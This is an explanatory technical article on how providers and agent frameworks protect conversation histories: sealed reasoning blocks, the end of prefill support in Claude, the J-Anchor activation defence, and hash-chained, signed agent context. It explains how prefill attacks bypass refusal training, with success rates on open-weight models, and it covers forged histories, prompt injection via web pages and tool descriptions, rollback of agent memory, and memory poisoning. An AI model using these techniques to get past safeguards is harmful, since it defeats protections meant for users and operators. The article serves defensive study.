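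Preserved thinking does not protect against an entirely invented history, which contains no reasoning blocks. Newer Claude models reject a prefilled reply, but they still accept complete assistant turns that they did not write. Anthropic explains how to add a turn from another company's model. The turn goes at the end as ordinary text and tool calls, and Claude's earlier reasoning stays valid.

These gaps make sense given the check's purpose, which Anthropic's help-centre article *Preserved thinking* (it shares its title with the developer page) describes as protection against distillation. Unauthorised distillation campaigns, which may use thousands of fake accounts, commonly edit the earlier turns of a conversation. Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the most abuse there. Anyone trying to steal reasoning has to send the sealed block back, so checking only requests that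 contain blocks is enough for that purpose. The check doesn't cover someone who makes the model believe in a conversation that never happened, because they can do so without a block.

Anthropic holds the keys and treats the developer's scaffold as a possible attacker, the reverse of Ouyang and Hou's design. As a side effect, preserved thinking helps an operator detect some tampering, because an intruder who edits a stored transcript and leaves the blocks in place will cause an error that gives the location of the change. But an intruder with write access to the file can also delete blocks, and the operator cannot verify the remaining ones without sending them to Anthropic.

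To authenticate the whole history, a provider would have to reject every assistant turn that lacks a sealed item. This would block sample exchanges, conversations that began with another company's model, and transcripts created before the rule.

The account rule has a clearer benefit for users. A developer who reads through a transcript before sharing it cannot see what private information the sealed reasoning contains, but if the blocks are account-bound, a stranger who finds the transcript cannot get Claude to use that reasoning. Anthropic notes that the rule also stops distillers from moving their collected transcripts to new accounts after a ban.

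### What developers have to change

The prefix check does not distinguish hostile edits to the history from the legitimate ones many scaffolds make. Anthropic says compaction is probably the most common legitimate case. A long-running agent often replaces its oldest turns with a summary and keeps the last few turns word for word, including their thinking blocks. The model produced those blocks with the full history in place, so they fail the check once the summary replaces the older turns.

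Simpler compaction, in which the scaffold sends only a summary and a new message, still works because no old blocks remain to fail. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, points this out in its guide to Claude Fable 5.1. The agent then loses its reasoning and the exact wording of its recent turns. Anthropic recommends its own compaction service, which can keep recent turns intact and never triggers the error. Developers who adopt it rely on the provider for a job their own software used to do.

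The check also causes problems for scaffolds that use temporary reminders. A scaffold might tell the model that the user cannot see a tool's output, then delete that message before the next request. On accounts with the check, the deletion invalidates every block that followed the reminder. Anthropic now offers a system message that stops reaching the model after one turn but stays in the transcript, so the prefix does not change.

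Changing an agent's tools can cause trouble because tool descriptions are part of the prefix. Adding a tool halfway through a session used to require editing the list at the start, but Anthropic has introduced a way to add or remove tools without editing that list. The list can also change without the developer's involvement, since an agent may get it from someone else's server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. If the list changes between two requests, Anthropic counts this as an edit for Claude Fable 5.2's blocks, but not for those of Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. A developer can avoid this by pinning the list to a fixed version.

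Dropping the affected blocks keeps a conversation going, but Anthropic warns that it can significantly increase the number of output tokens, presumably because the model has to redo some of its reasoning. Anthropic gives no figure for the increase, but output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 cost $40 per million, against $8 for input, so it describes dropping as a stopgap. Dropping is more useful for testing, because a developer can run a session with it switched on and use the list of removed blocks to find each place where the scaffold edits the history.

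Switching models also causes problems. If Claude Fable 5.2 refuses a request and the software falls back to one of the permitted alternatives, the second model starts without the first one's reasoning. Anthropic expects the first turn after such a switch to cost more and take longer. Customers of a router can also find it hard to predict whether the prefix check will apply. OpenRouter reported that some companies serving Fable 5.1 already enforced the check and that the others could start at any time.

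### Cleaning up after a leak or an injection

Encrypted reasoning makes a contaminated transcript harder to repair. Suppose an agent reads a web page with hostile instructions early in a session, and the operator notices a hundred messages later. Deleting the page's text is not enough, because the model may have repeated the instructions or acted on them in reasoning that the operator cannot read. The same problem arises when a user pastes a password by mistake.

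Anthropic therefore tells developers to remove the text and every thinking block after its first appearance. On accounts with the prefix check, those blocks would fail the check anyway once the text was gone. The agent keeps the visible conversation but loses all its reasoning from that point on, including reasoning unrelated to the attack. The later an operator discovers the problem, the more reasoning is lost, and the seals don't help detect it sooner because the blocks are genuine.

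### When genuine blocks fail

Providers can also cause errors. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) describes an incident on 23 January in which the API rejected thinking blocks as having invalid signatures. It affected developers who split their traffic among Anthropic's own API and the Amazon and Google clouds. Each of the three worked normally on its own, but a block from one could fail on another.

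Anthropic announced that it had identified the problem at 05:09 UTC and closed the incident at 07:47. The repair covered only new requests. Responses received between midnight and 08:00 could still cause errors if developers later sent them to a different platform, so some stored transcripts stayed partly unusable after the service recovered. The incident report gives no cause. Nobody had tampered with those transcripts, but developers could not confirm this themselves because only the provider can verify a block.

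The OpenAI failures that LiteLLM investigated had a similar effect for a different reason. Large customers often spread requests over several accounts to get more capacity. The first request of a conversation succeeded, but a follow-up failed if it reached an account in another organisation, so failures became more common as customers added accounts. One existing workaround kept each user on a single account, which lost most of the extra capacity. Kankute and colleagues instead labelled each encrypted item with the account that produced it, and tied a request to that account only if it contained such an item. Their first version didn't handle streamed responses, and they corrected it a week later.

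An individual can run into the same rule. In *Codex App*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user of the company's coding agent reported switching from a ChatGPT login to a separate API key after reaching a usage limit. The session would not resume because its encrypted content belonged to the old organisation. The user had tried pasting the conversation into a new session by hand, but this lost detail. Another user replied that the only way to continue was to delete the reasoning from the files on disk, and expected other parts of the session to fail after that.

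### The savings from an unedited history

Developers have a financial reason to leave the history unchanged even if no one checks it. With *prompt caching*, providers store the processed beginning of a prompt and charge less when a later request starts with exactly the same text. Anthropic's *Cache diagnostics* gives examples of small changes that silently lose the discount, such as moving a tool to a different position or including a timestamp in the system prompt.

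Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of ordinary input and $0.20 per million tokens of cached input, a fortieth of the price. Resending a 100,000-token history costs 80 cents without the cache and 2 cents with it. Over 50 requests, the total is $40 without the cache or $1 with it, excluding new text, output and the cost of writing to the cache. An edit loses the discount only for the text after it, so changing the system prompt costs much more than changing the last message.

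Preserved thinking and prompt caching therefore both encourage developers to add to the end of a conversation without changing earlier content. A scaffold that already worked this way to save money needs few changes to pass the prefix check. A scaffold that edited its history often paid more as a result, and the new error exposes the edits behind that hidden cost. Anthropic lists better use of the cache as a benefit of preserved thinking, but the saving comes from leaving the history unedited rather than from the cryptography, so a careful developer could have had it before August 2026.

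Compaction is the main exception. It loses the cached text once but makes the history much shorter on every later request, so it may still save money even when the prefix check rejects the edit. For an agent that runs for days, the practical options are to use Anthropic's compaction service or to start afresh from a summary, without the old reasoning.

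## Prefilled replies in closed and open-weight models

Anthropic's prefix check covers the text before a thinking block, whereas a prefill enters the context later, as the start of the model's next reply. A company that hosts a model can refuse prefills, but it can't enforce that rule on someone who runs the model on their own computer.

### Why the first tokens matter so much

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. If x is the context and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

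P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". In a prefill, somebody else fixes the first k tokens, here called a₁ to aₖ, and the model chooses its first token of its own from this distribution:

P(yₖ₊₁ | x, a₁, …, aₖ)

The first k factors of the product have dropped out, so it no longer matters how unlikely the model was to begin that way. The formula also has no term for who chose the earlier tokens, so prefilled and generated tokens are the same kind of input.

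Refusal training largely affects the first words of a reply, which a prefill replaces. According to *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), safety training often teaches a model to give refusal words a high probability immediately after a harmful request. A 99% refusal rate measured without a prefill, for example, would describe only how the model begins its own replies. After a prefill, the model has to break off an answer already under way in order to refuse, and a model trained mostly on replies that refuse from the first word has had few examples of doing this. An opening that implies agreement also makes a refusal less likely to come next.

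### The end of prefill support in Claude

Anthropic used to recommend prefilling. Its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* called it a "powerful technique" for enforcing output formats, skipping introductions and keeping a role-play character consistent. Anthropic noted at the time that prefilling worked only when the model's extended reasoning was off.

Anthropic ended support for prefilled replies with Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The change applies to Claude Mythos Preview and to every model from the 4.6 generation on. For these models, the API returns an error if the last message in a request is a partial assistant message. Older models still accept prefills, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic still lists as a current model.

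According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the reason is that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefill unnecessary. The guide also lists what developers used prefill for and what they should do instead.

| Former use of a prefill | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Forcing a fixed output format or one of a set of labels | Structured outputs, or a tool that accepts only the listed labels |
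| Skipping introductory phrases | An instruction in the system prompt, with any leftovers removed afterwards |
| Getting past unnecessary refusals | A clear request, since newer models refuse more appropriately |
| Continuing a reply that was cut off | A user message that quotes the end of the reply and asks the model to go on, or a fresh attempt |
| Repeating reminders in a long conversation | Reminders in the user's turn, through a tool or during compaction |

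Structured outputs are the most direct substitute for prefilled replies. The developer supplies a schema describing the fields that the reply must contain, and the API guarantees that the reply conforms to it. Anthropic took the feature out of beta on its own API a week before Opus 4.6 was released. Organisations that manage their own encryption keys cannot use it with Claude Fable 5.2, so Anthropic tells them to check the output in their own code. Forcing the model to call a particular tool, another way to fix the form of a reply, also stopped working with Fable 5.1.

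Under the rule, a developer who wants to continue a cut-off reply quotes the unfinished text in a user message instead of prefilling it. The model still reads the text, but it chooses the first token of the new reply itself. If the quoted text is harmful, the model can refuse there, where its training is strongest.

Some software broke because it had been sending prefills unintentionally. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes failures in a framework for building agents when a stored conversation ended with an assistant turn. Agno now adds a user message to the end of such conversations, whichever cloud platform serves the model. In June 2026, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity posted the same error in *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, a thread on Google's developer forum, and could not tell whether Anthropic or Google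 had changed something. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that the company's coding agent can find and replace prefills for developers who know their code relies on them.

The rule does not stop anyone from inventing earlier turns, and it does not apply to all hosted models. Struppek and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that several providers' APIs supported prefilling.

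### When the attacker runs the model

Anthropic can enforce its rule because its own server turns the list of messages into tokens. The server checks the role of the last message before the model receives anything, and customers cannot bypass this check. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it with software of their choice. That software builds the token sequence, and the model will continue any sequence it receives. The publisher could ship a program that rejects prefills, but an attacker can edit the program or use a different one.

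A signature fails for the same reason. Cryptography lets an honest verifier detect a change, but here the attacker controls the only verifier and can delete the software that checks the signature. The attacker can also sign a prefill, because local software that signs the model's genuine replies needs the signing key on the same machine.

Struppek and colleagues tested 23 kinds of prefill on 50 open-weight models from six developers and found every model vulnerable, often with success rates above 95% for an attacker who could try all 23. They also sent each harmful request the same number of times without a prefill, and most of the large recent models refused far more often, so repeated attempts alone do not explain the result.

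Even an open-weight model that resisted every prefill would not be safe from misuse by people who run it themselves, since others have already edited the weights of some open models to remove refusals. Three such versions tested by Struppek and colleagues gave harmful answers to between 78% and 98% of requests without a prefill, roughly as often as the original models did with prefills.

### Restoring a refusal from inside the model

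A defence can also work on the model's activations while the model processes the prefill. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) starts from the observation that a model may still register a request as harmful after a prefill has led it to answer.

Yang and colleagues measure this with the *Jacobian lens*, a recent tool for translating activations into words. For each layer, the lens uses a matrix that estimates how a small change in that layer's activations would change the final layer's, averaged over ordinary text. The final layer determines the next word, so the matrix links activations in the middle of the network to particular words. They used the lens to find the activation directions for a list of refusal words and a list of harm words. On both the refusal and harm scales, zero is the average for harmless prompts and each point is one standard deviation.

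In 572 trials on Llama 3.1 8B with a short prefill, 383 attacks succeeded. In the successful attacks, the refusal score fell from 1.57 to 0.72 during the prefill and averaged 0.23 in the text the model then wrote. The harm score fell much less, from 1.55 to 1.30 during the prefill, and then averaged 1.15. In the failed attacks, the refusal score stayed at 1.58 in the model's own text. Yang and colleagues call the pattern *refusal-state erosion*.

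J-Anchor tries to reverse it without retraining the model:

1. It reads both scores at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The prefill comes after this position, so it cannot affect these readings, which serve as the *anchor*.
2. It takes the higher of the two scores in each of three layers and averages them. If the average is 0.75 or less, J-Anchor leaves the model alone.
3. Otherwise, it sets a target for the refusal score, which is the higher of the two anchor scores multiplied by two or three, depending on the model.
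4. At every token of the prefill, it compares the current refusal score with the target. If the score is too low, it adds to the activations along the refusal directions, in proportion to the gap. It continues to do this while the model writes, but only when the score drops below its anchor value.

The tests used four small open-weight models and 572 harmful requests from three sets. The two prefills were a short opening, the same for every request, and 500 tokens of a harmful answer written by a different model. The ranges in the table cover the three sets of requests. The last column gives the share of harmless XSTest questions, written to resemble harmful ones, that the model refused.

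| Model | Short prefill: success without and with J-Anchor | 500-token prefill: success without and with J-Anchor | Safe prompts refused without and with J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54–65%, then 0–4% | 88–90%, then 0–3% | 7.6%, then 7.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 81–89%, then 0–1% | 91–94%, then 0% | 12.0%, then 16.0% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 64–79%, then 0% | 83–92%, then 0–1% | 6.0%, then 6.4% |
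| Qwen3 8B | 68–82%, then 0–5% | 82–91%, then 1–12% | 4.0%, then 5.6% |

For comparison, Yang and colleagues also tested a method that trains a model to recover after a harmful opening. On Llama 3.1, the short prefill then succeeded in at most 1% of cases, but the 500-token prefill still succeeded in 56% to 66%. Training a model to refuse slightly later in a reply evidently does not teach it to refuse at every point.

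The refusal directions matter to J-Anchor's success on Llama and the two Qwen models. When the researchers pushed the activations in random directions instead, the short prefill still succeeded in 35% to 50% of cases on these models. The cause is less clear on Gemma, where random pushes reduced the prefill's success to 0.3%, almost as low as with J-Anchor. Any disturbance may be enough to stop Gemma from giving a usable harmful answer.

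J-Anchor appears to interfere little with ordinary use, but the measured effect depends on which judge is used. A second judge, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also rated J-Anchor as stopping most attacks, but on another set of safe prompts it found that Gemma's wrongful refusals rose from 3.0% to 11.7%. The choice of judge also affects a comparison with Any-Depth Alignment, a defence that repeatedly inserts the assistant marker into the reply to make the model reassess the request. When Any-Depth Alignment used a trained classifier to read the activations at those points, Gemma refused 60.4% of XSTest prompts according to the first judge, compared with 16.0% under J-Anchor. The second judge's figures were 12.8% and 15.6%, which reverses the order.

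Accuracy changed by at most three percentage points on each of two sets of 100 mathematics problems, too little to distinguish from chance. Without the threshold in step 2, Qwen3.5's accuracy on the harder set fell from 87% to 43%. Yang and colleagues give no figure for the extra computing time. They tested ordinary use only without a prefill, so it is unclear how J-Anchor affects a developer who prefills a reply for an honest reason, such as setting its format.

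Nobody has yet tested J-Anchor against a prefill designed to defeat it. In the closest test, an attacker adapted its user messages to the defended model over up to ten turns, then added a 500-token prefill. The attack succeeded in 14% of conversations, compared with 89% without the defence. Nearly all the failures came from step 2, where J-Anchor never switched on in 16 of the 100 conversations. Of those 16, 13 ended in a harmful answer, compared with one of the other 84. An attacker who knew about the threshold would therefore probably focus on making the request look harmless before the reply begins.

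J-Anchor is also software that runs alongside the weights, so an attacker with a private copy of the model can leave it out. It suits a company that hosts an open-weight model for others and wants to keep prefill available for honest customers. A host with no need for prefill could reject it, as Anthropic does.

J-Anchor also does not detect whether a prefill took place. It activates based on scores measured before any prefill starts, so those scores are the same whether or not one follows. It therefore switches on for a harmful request even if the model writes the entire reply itself, and stays off for a false but harmless prefill, such as a wrong temperature at the start of a weather report. J-Anchor does not depend on whether a model can recognise text it did not write.

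## Hash-chained context in agent frameworks

J-Anchor works on the model's activations, and the sealed reasoning blocks depend on keys that only the provider holds. A company that runs its own agent can also check the record in the scaffold, before any model reads it. Most proposals for this use a hash chain, but they differ in who holds the key and how the software checks that a valid record is also the latest one.

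### A chain over three turns

Take three turns from the weather agent: the user's question, the tool's result of 15 degrees, and the model's answer. A hash chain gives each turn a digest that covers both the turn and the previous digest:

Dₙ = H(Dₙ₋₁ ‖ turnₙ)

H is the hash function, the double bar joins two pieces of data end to end, and D₀ is a fixed starting value. The holder of a secret key K then computes a MAC over the last digest, T = MAC(K, D₃).

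Real digests are too long to follow by eye, so the table below uses a toy function with three-digit results. Starting from 0, the function multiplies the previous digest by 31, adds a number that represents the new turn, and keeps the last three digits. For turn two, 31 × 204 + 615 = 6,939, so the digest is 939.

| Turn | Number for the turn | Digest | Number after the edit | Digest after the edit |
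|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The user asks about the weather | 204 | 204 | 204 | 204 |
| 2. The tool returns 15 degrees, which somebody changes to 35 | 615 | 939 | 635 | 959 |
| 3. The model answers | 330 | 439 | 330 | 059 |

Turn three has the same text as before, but its digest changes because it is computed from D₂. When the scaffold next loads the transcript, it recomputes the chain, gets 059 instead of 439, and finds that the tag no longer matches. One tag on the last digest therefore protects all three turns. If the old digests are still in the file, the scaffold can also trace the edit to turn two, where the first mismatch occurs.

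If the file contains the digests but no tag, anyone who changes turn two can also replace 939 with 959 and 439 with 059, and recomputing the chain then won't detect the change. As with a single digest, the last value has to be stored somewhere they cannot write to.

Designers of tamper-evident logs dealt with this problem long before language-model agents existed. Crosby and Wallach formalised logs whose keeper may be dishonest, according to *MutMem* (Saidi, 2026). The keeper signs short commitments to the log's contents, and others can check that an entry belongs to the log and that a newer version extends an older one. Saidi applies the same reasoning to agent memory. An attacker who edits an entry can recompute the rest of the chain, but cannot produce signatures for the new values.

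### Restoring an older version

A keyed chain still has the same replay problem as the signed chatbot histories. In a *rollback*, an attacker copies the whole transcript and its tag on Monday, then puts them back on Friday. *Truncation*, which removes only the newest turns, has the same effect if the attacker kept the tag for the last remaining turn.

*ElephantAgent* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that completes a payment and records it. An attacker then replaces the agent's encrypted memory with a copy from just before, in which the payment is still pending, and the agent pays again. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't have to read or change the file.

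The remedy is a separate record of which state is the latest. In ElephantAgent, a *ledger* service on other machines keeps a numbered list of digests. A component called the Context Guard, which runs beside the agent, uses the ledger for each user query:

1. The guard computes a digest of the agent's tool descriptions and memory, which includes the transcript.
2. It sends the ledger a fresh random number. The ledger returns its latest digest and sequence number, signed together with that random number.
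3. If the digests or sequence numbers differ, the guard stops the query. Otherwise the agent plans and acts, using a copy in protected memory that nobody can swap after the check.
4. The guard works out the digest of the next state and sends it to the ledger, which accepts only the next number in the sequence. The guard saves the new state to disk after it has the ledger's signed receipt.

Without the random number, an attacker could restore last week's memory and replay the ledger's matching answer from that week. The design's drawback is that the agent stops working if the guard cannot reach the ledger.

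Because the digest includes tool descriptions, it also detects a "rug pull", in which a tool's supplier shows a harmless description for approval and later adds hostile instructions to it. It does not detect hostile text that arrives through a normal tool result, because the guard records that as a legitimate change. ElephantAgent keeps snapshots for such cases. Once an auditor finds the step where the hostile text entered, the guard restores the last snapshot before it. The guard also closes the old ledger with a final entry that matches no possible state, so nobody can resume the contaminated session.

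### Authenticated prompts and context

The most ambitious proposal, *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026), combines a hash chain with rules about what the agent may do. The system is built on a platform from MACAW Security, Rajagopalan's company. It leaves the model unchanged and checks what passes between the model and its tools.

An *authenticated prompt* is a signed instruction. The user's request is the root, and the agent derives further prompts from it. For example, a request to analyse quarterly sales might lead to a search for revenue figures in a particular report. Each prompt contains its text, an identifier, its parent's identifier and a policy, and the agent signs all of these together with its private key. Each prompt also includes the text and signature of its parent and of the root.

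This keeps prompts small however long the chain gets. But the prompt at step five contains only the user's request and step four, so anyone checking the whole chain has to get steps one to three elsewhere.

*Authenticated context* is the agent's working record: the conversation, intermediate results and proofs of completed steps. Each context belongs to one *principal*, the user or agent whose identity it carries, and only that principal can update it. The context also has a sequence number that rises with every operation. Its chain is slightly different from the one in the weather example:

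Hₙ₊₁ = SHA256(Hₙ ‖ σ ‖ result)

Here σ is the caller's signature on the request that produced the result. SHA-256 has no key, so anyone can recompute the digests, and the protection comes from the signatures. The weather tool signs its result with its own key, so an editor who changes 15 to 35 cannot produce a valid signature for the new result. A verifier has to check the tool's signature as well as the chain, or compare the last digest with a copy that the editor cannot change.

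*Attestations* are signed statements that an operation has finished. The software can require one before the next step. For example, it can stop an agent from using customer records until the context contains proof that another tool anonymised them. In another example, the software rejects an approval more than five minutes old.

The sequence number prevents an old request from being sent to a newer context. It may not prevent a rollback, because restoring an old context also restores its old number. Rajagopalan and Rao do not describe an independent copy of the latest number like the one in ElephantAgent's ledger.

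### Four theorems about permissions

Each policy has three parts: a set of allowed resources A, a set of denied resources D, and constraints C, such as a limit on requests. When an agent derives a prompt, the software combines the parent's policy with those of the tool and the organisation. For two policies, the rule is:

A′ = A₁ ∩ A₂, D′ = D₁ ∪ D₂, C′ = the stricter of C₁ and C₂

A resource stays allowed only if both policies allow it, and one denial is enough to block it. If one policy permits 100 requests and the other 20, the limit is 20. Rajagopalan and Rao prove four theorems about this rule:

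- **Monotonic restriction:** a derived prompt never has more permissions than its ancestors.
- **Transitive denial:** if a prompt's policy denies a resource, so do the policies of all its descendants.
- **Bounded derivation:** no line of prompts exceeds a fixed depth, because the verifier rejects any that do.
- **No privilege escalation:** no descendant can use a resource that the root denies.

The proofs are short because they rely on the fact that the intersection of two sets cannot be larger than either set. The theorems hold however badly the model behaves, which is an advantage over a filter that an attacker can evade with the right wording. But they cover only permissions. The paper lists tamper evidence as a property of the chain without proving it, and its table of guarantees attributes replay protection to the theorem about depth, which does not address replay.

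The protection offered by a theorem about inherited rules also depends on the rules being right. In one worked example, the policy denies every name that matches "\*credential\*", and the agent tries to open a file called "cred.txt". The paper marks the attempt as blocked. With ordinary wildcards it would succeed even if every prompt inherited the rule correctly, because "cred.txt" does not contain "credential". Rajagopalan and Rao name policy writing as the biggest limitation and acknowledge that an agent can misuse permissions it legitimately has.

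### Twenty-four attacks

The tests used 24 attack variants in six categories.

| Category | Variants | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | 4 | Signatures and pattern matching |
| Disguised instructions, such as encoded text | 5 | Checking the final parameters at the tool |
| Rephrased requests that drift from the original purpose | 5 | A language model that compares them with the root prompt |
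| False history or tool results | 3 | Hash chain and attestations |
| Harmless-looking steps that add up to a forbidden one | 4 | Combined policies |
| Replay | 3 | Sequence numbers and timestamps |

Rajagopalan and Rao report 100% detection, no false positives and 1.8% overhead. They say they will publish the full evaluation only after a venue accepts the paper. They do not say how many harmless runs they tested, so readers cannot tell how reliable the false-positive figure is.

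The 100% figure also combines results for two kinds of protection. For rephrased requests, the defence relies on a language model's judgement, which an attacker may be able to fool, and the paper classes this layer as advisory. Only three of the 24 variants test the hash chain and attestations against a false history, and the paper's two lists of those three disagree. One includes a gradual expansion of permissions, and the other has a fabricated tool result and a copied attestation. The tests are best read as showing that each mechanism works on the case its designers had in mind.

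The paper gives no latency in milliseconds. A companion paper, *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026), reports that each check takes less than a millisecond. It also reports 100% detection and no false positives on 174 test cases, in a system that connects to nine agent frameworks and protocols.

### A2AS and hashes in the prompt

*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much lighter check. Software wraps each user message and each tool response in opening and closing tags that contain an *integrity hash*, which it computes from the item's origin, content and metadata. If the hash is wrong, the software can reject the item and log the whole request. The paper's 18 contributors include employees of Amazon's cloud division, Google, Meta and Cisco, and they hope that A2AS will become an industry standard.

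Neelou and colleagues compare this to HMAC, a common type of MAC, which suggests that the hash uses a secret key. But the framework specifies no algorithm, no key and no place to store one. Without a key, the hash has the same weakness as the untagged chain.

The hashes in the examples are eight characters long, though they may be shortened for display. If they are complete hexadecimal values, there are only about 4.3 billion possibilities, so an ordinary computer could find a second text with the same unkeyed hash.

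The framework also describes separate hashes rather than a chain, so the remaining items would still pass if somebody deleted one or changed their order. In the examples, the assistant's turns have no hash. Visitors could forge these turns, among others, in the chatbot plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied.

The tags are also meant to show the model where outside content begins and ends. The model can see the hash but has no practical way to recompute it while reading, so ordinary software has to check integrity beforehand. Neelou and colleagues describe the overhead from the extra tokens as minimal, but they report no measurements of overhead or protection.

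### Signed changes to a memory's weight

Saidi's MutMem addresses a narrower problem, distinguishing an agent memory system's own changes to a memory's weight from unauthorised edits to the database. His system, HOM-AIMOS, gives each stored memory a weight between 0.1 and 3, which affects how often the system retrieves it. The weight rises when a memory proves useful and falls when it doesn't.

An internal service called the *housekeeper* signs the company's identifier, the memory's identifier, the old weight, the new weight and the digest of a provenance record, so a signature made for one memory or company is invalid for another. In tests on a separate database, the system rejected seven kinds of improper change, including direct edits, reused signatures and two competing successors to the same state. The verifiers also detected four kinds of tampering that Saidi carried out in the database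 itself.

Signing did not keep hostile content out, and Saidi did not expect it to. In a separate test with 100 target questions, the system accepted all 500 hostile passages and signed them correctly. A classifier then labelled all 500 as likely poison. At least one hostile passage reached the top five search results for 94 of the 100 questions without the labels, and for none with them. Saidi had tuned the classifier on the same 100 targets, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar attacks.

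### Where the keys are

An attacker who can use the signing key doesn't have to break the chain. The designs put that key in quite different places.

| Design | Location of the key | What an attacker gains by taking over that component |
|---|---|---|
| The keyed chain in the weather example | The scaffold process | The power to rewrite the whole history and tag it again |
| Rajagopalan and Rao | Each agent and tool has a private key, and a central registry holds the public keys | An agent's key allows requests within that agent's permissions, a tool's key allows false results from that tool, and the registry allows impersonation of any agent |
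| A2AS | Unspecified | Unknown |
| ElephantAgent | The ledger service, on protected hardware | The power to pass off an old or altered state as the latest one |
| MutMem | The housekeeper service in the memory system | The power to authorise any weight change within the limits until somebody revokes the key |

The simplest arrangement is to keep the key in the scaffold's own process. By default, Rajagopalan and Rao also run the checks there, as a library inside the application. They assume an attacker who controls the application's logic cannot corrupt the library's memory, and compare breaching that boundary to compromising the operating system's kernel.

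That is a strong assumption for a coding agent. If the agent can run commands under the same user account as its scaffold, a successful injection might let it read the scaffold's key or replace the library. The design also allows checks in a *sidecar*, a separate process that an operator could run under a different account. The other side of each exchange also makes its own checks, so a corrupted agent cannot make an honest tool exceed its policy.

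Giving each tool its own key limits the damage further. Someone who steals a weather tool's key can forge temperatures but cannot sign results from the payroll database. The central services are a more useful target, because whoever controls the registry can attach a new public key to any name. The platform also issues the key pairs, so an attacker inside the platform could presumably copy private keys as it issues them.

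Jin and colleagues use a *trusted execution environment*, a hardware feature that isolates a program and its memory from the rest of the machine. The ledger's key exists only inside such environments. Before using the ledger, the guard requests *remote attestation*, evidence from the hardware about which code is running in the environment. An operator with full control of the ordinary disk therefore cannot read the key or roll back the ledger.

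Hardware prevents theft of the key more reliably than misuse of it. Somebody who takes over the Context Guard can submit a false next state, and the ledger will sign it. Jin and colleagues also run the agent's host software and the guard in a protected environment, and treat both as trusted. A company that put only the signing key in a hardware module, while running the scaffold on an ordinary server, would get much less protection, because the module would sign whatever the scaffold sent.

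### Rotation, exact bytes and approved edits

Operators replace keys regularly and revoke stolen ones, but signatures made with old keys must remain checkable. Saidi handles this with *epochs*, periods in which one key is valid. Each signature refers to its exact epoch, and the verifier needs the history of keys and revocations as well as the current key. A thief can still authorise changes until somebody notices the theft and revokes the key.

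Rajagopalan and Rao avoid scheduled key rotation by giving each session new keys that expire when it ends. A stolen key then affects only one session. The registry must keep the expired public keys for as long as anyone might want to audit the session, so a system with many short-lived agents accumulates many keys.

Serialisation, the conversion of a record into bytes, must order the fields, mark where each one ends and write numbers consistently. If software joins a company name and a memory's name without marking where the first ends, "ab" followed by "c" gives the same bytes as "a" followed by "bc", and one signature would be valid for both pairs. Saidi prevents this by putting the company name's length before the name. Programming languages may also write the same decimal number differently, so MutMem converts each weight to a whole number of thousandths before hashing it, which gives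 2,901 possible levels.

A follow-up, *MutMem-V2* (2026), specifies 18 kinds of record and 37 reasons why verifying a retrieval can fail. Separate implementations in JavaScript (Node) and Python gave the same verdict and main reason in all 72 test cases. A team that wants outsiders to check its signatures has to do similar specification and testing work, because if two programs encode the same record differently by even one byte, the check will report tampering.

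Legitimate edits are harder to handle because even careful encoding can't distinguish them from attacks. For example, a user may correct an instruction file that the agent reads at the start of each session. Jin and colleagues' guard would treat this as tampering, so a later version of their paper adds an approval step. The user approves the exact text before and after the change, and the approval covers only that change. The design also leaves out build outputs and log files because other programs constantly rewrite them. Text from these files enters the protected record only if the agent reads it through a tool.

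ElephantAgent takes a digest of the whole current state, so a compaction summary written during normal query handling could become part of the next state. In a chain over individual turns, replacing turns one and two with a summary changes every later digest. The scaffold can either keep the full log and add the summary as a new entry, which takes storage, or start a new chain from the summary and delete the old turns, after which nobody can check the summary against them.

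Saidi's system never deletes an individual memory. Corrections create new versions, and the only way to delete anything is to erase the entire database. This preserves evidence of an attack, but it seems a poor fit for a service whose users may ask it to delete something personal.

### Measured overheads

In the July 2026 version of their paper, Jin and colleagues timed ElephantAgent on three small tasks, with 50 valid runs of each. They chose a fast model, Qwen-Flash, so that slow replies would not hide the time the checks added. The table gives average times in milliseconds.

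| Task | Unprotected agent | ElephantAgent | Difference | Verifying and updating the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting email | 2,249 | 2,324 | 74 | 9.5 |
| Fixing a code bug | 2,359 | 2,412 | 53 | 9.7 |
| Scheduling a meeting | 2,831 | 2,950 | 119 | 9.5 |

The protected runs took 1.02 to 1.04 times as long overall as the unprotected ones. Most of the increase did not come from hash-based verification, although Giovanny and colleagues cite the whole range as its overhead. Verifying and updating the state took under 10 milliseconds per query, including calls to the ledger, or about 0.4% of the unprotected time. Nearly all the rest of the increase came from the task itself taking longer. This may be because only the protected agent ran in an isolated virtual machine, but the model's speed also varies between runs, and the paper reports no measure of spread.

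Starting the system took 1.8 seconds, compared with 0.22 seconds without protection, mostly because of remote attestation and setting up the ledger. All the machines were in one data centre, but ElephantAgent contacts the ledger twice per query, so if the ledger were far away, network delays could easily take longer than the cryptography. ElephantAgent checks the stored state only once per query, however many tools the agent calls, whereas Rajagopalan and Rao's design checks every call.

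The paper contains no attack trials. Jin and colleagues argue that detection follows from the design's assumptions and that measuring a detection rate would therefore add nothing. Their argument is reasonable for the mathematics, but trials could still have exposed mistakes in the software.

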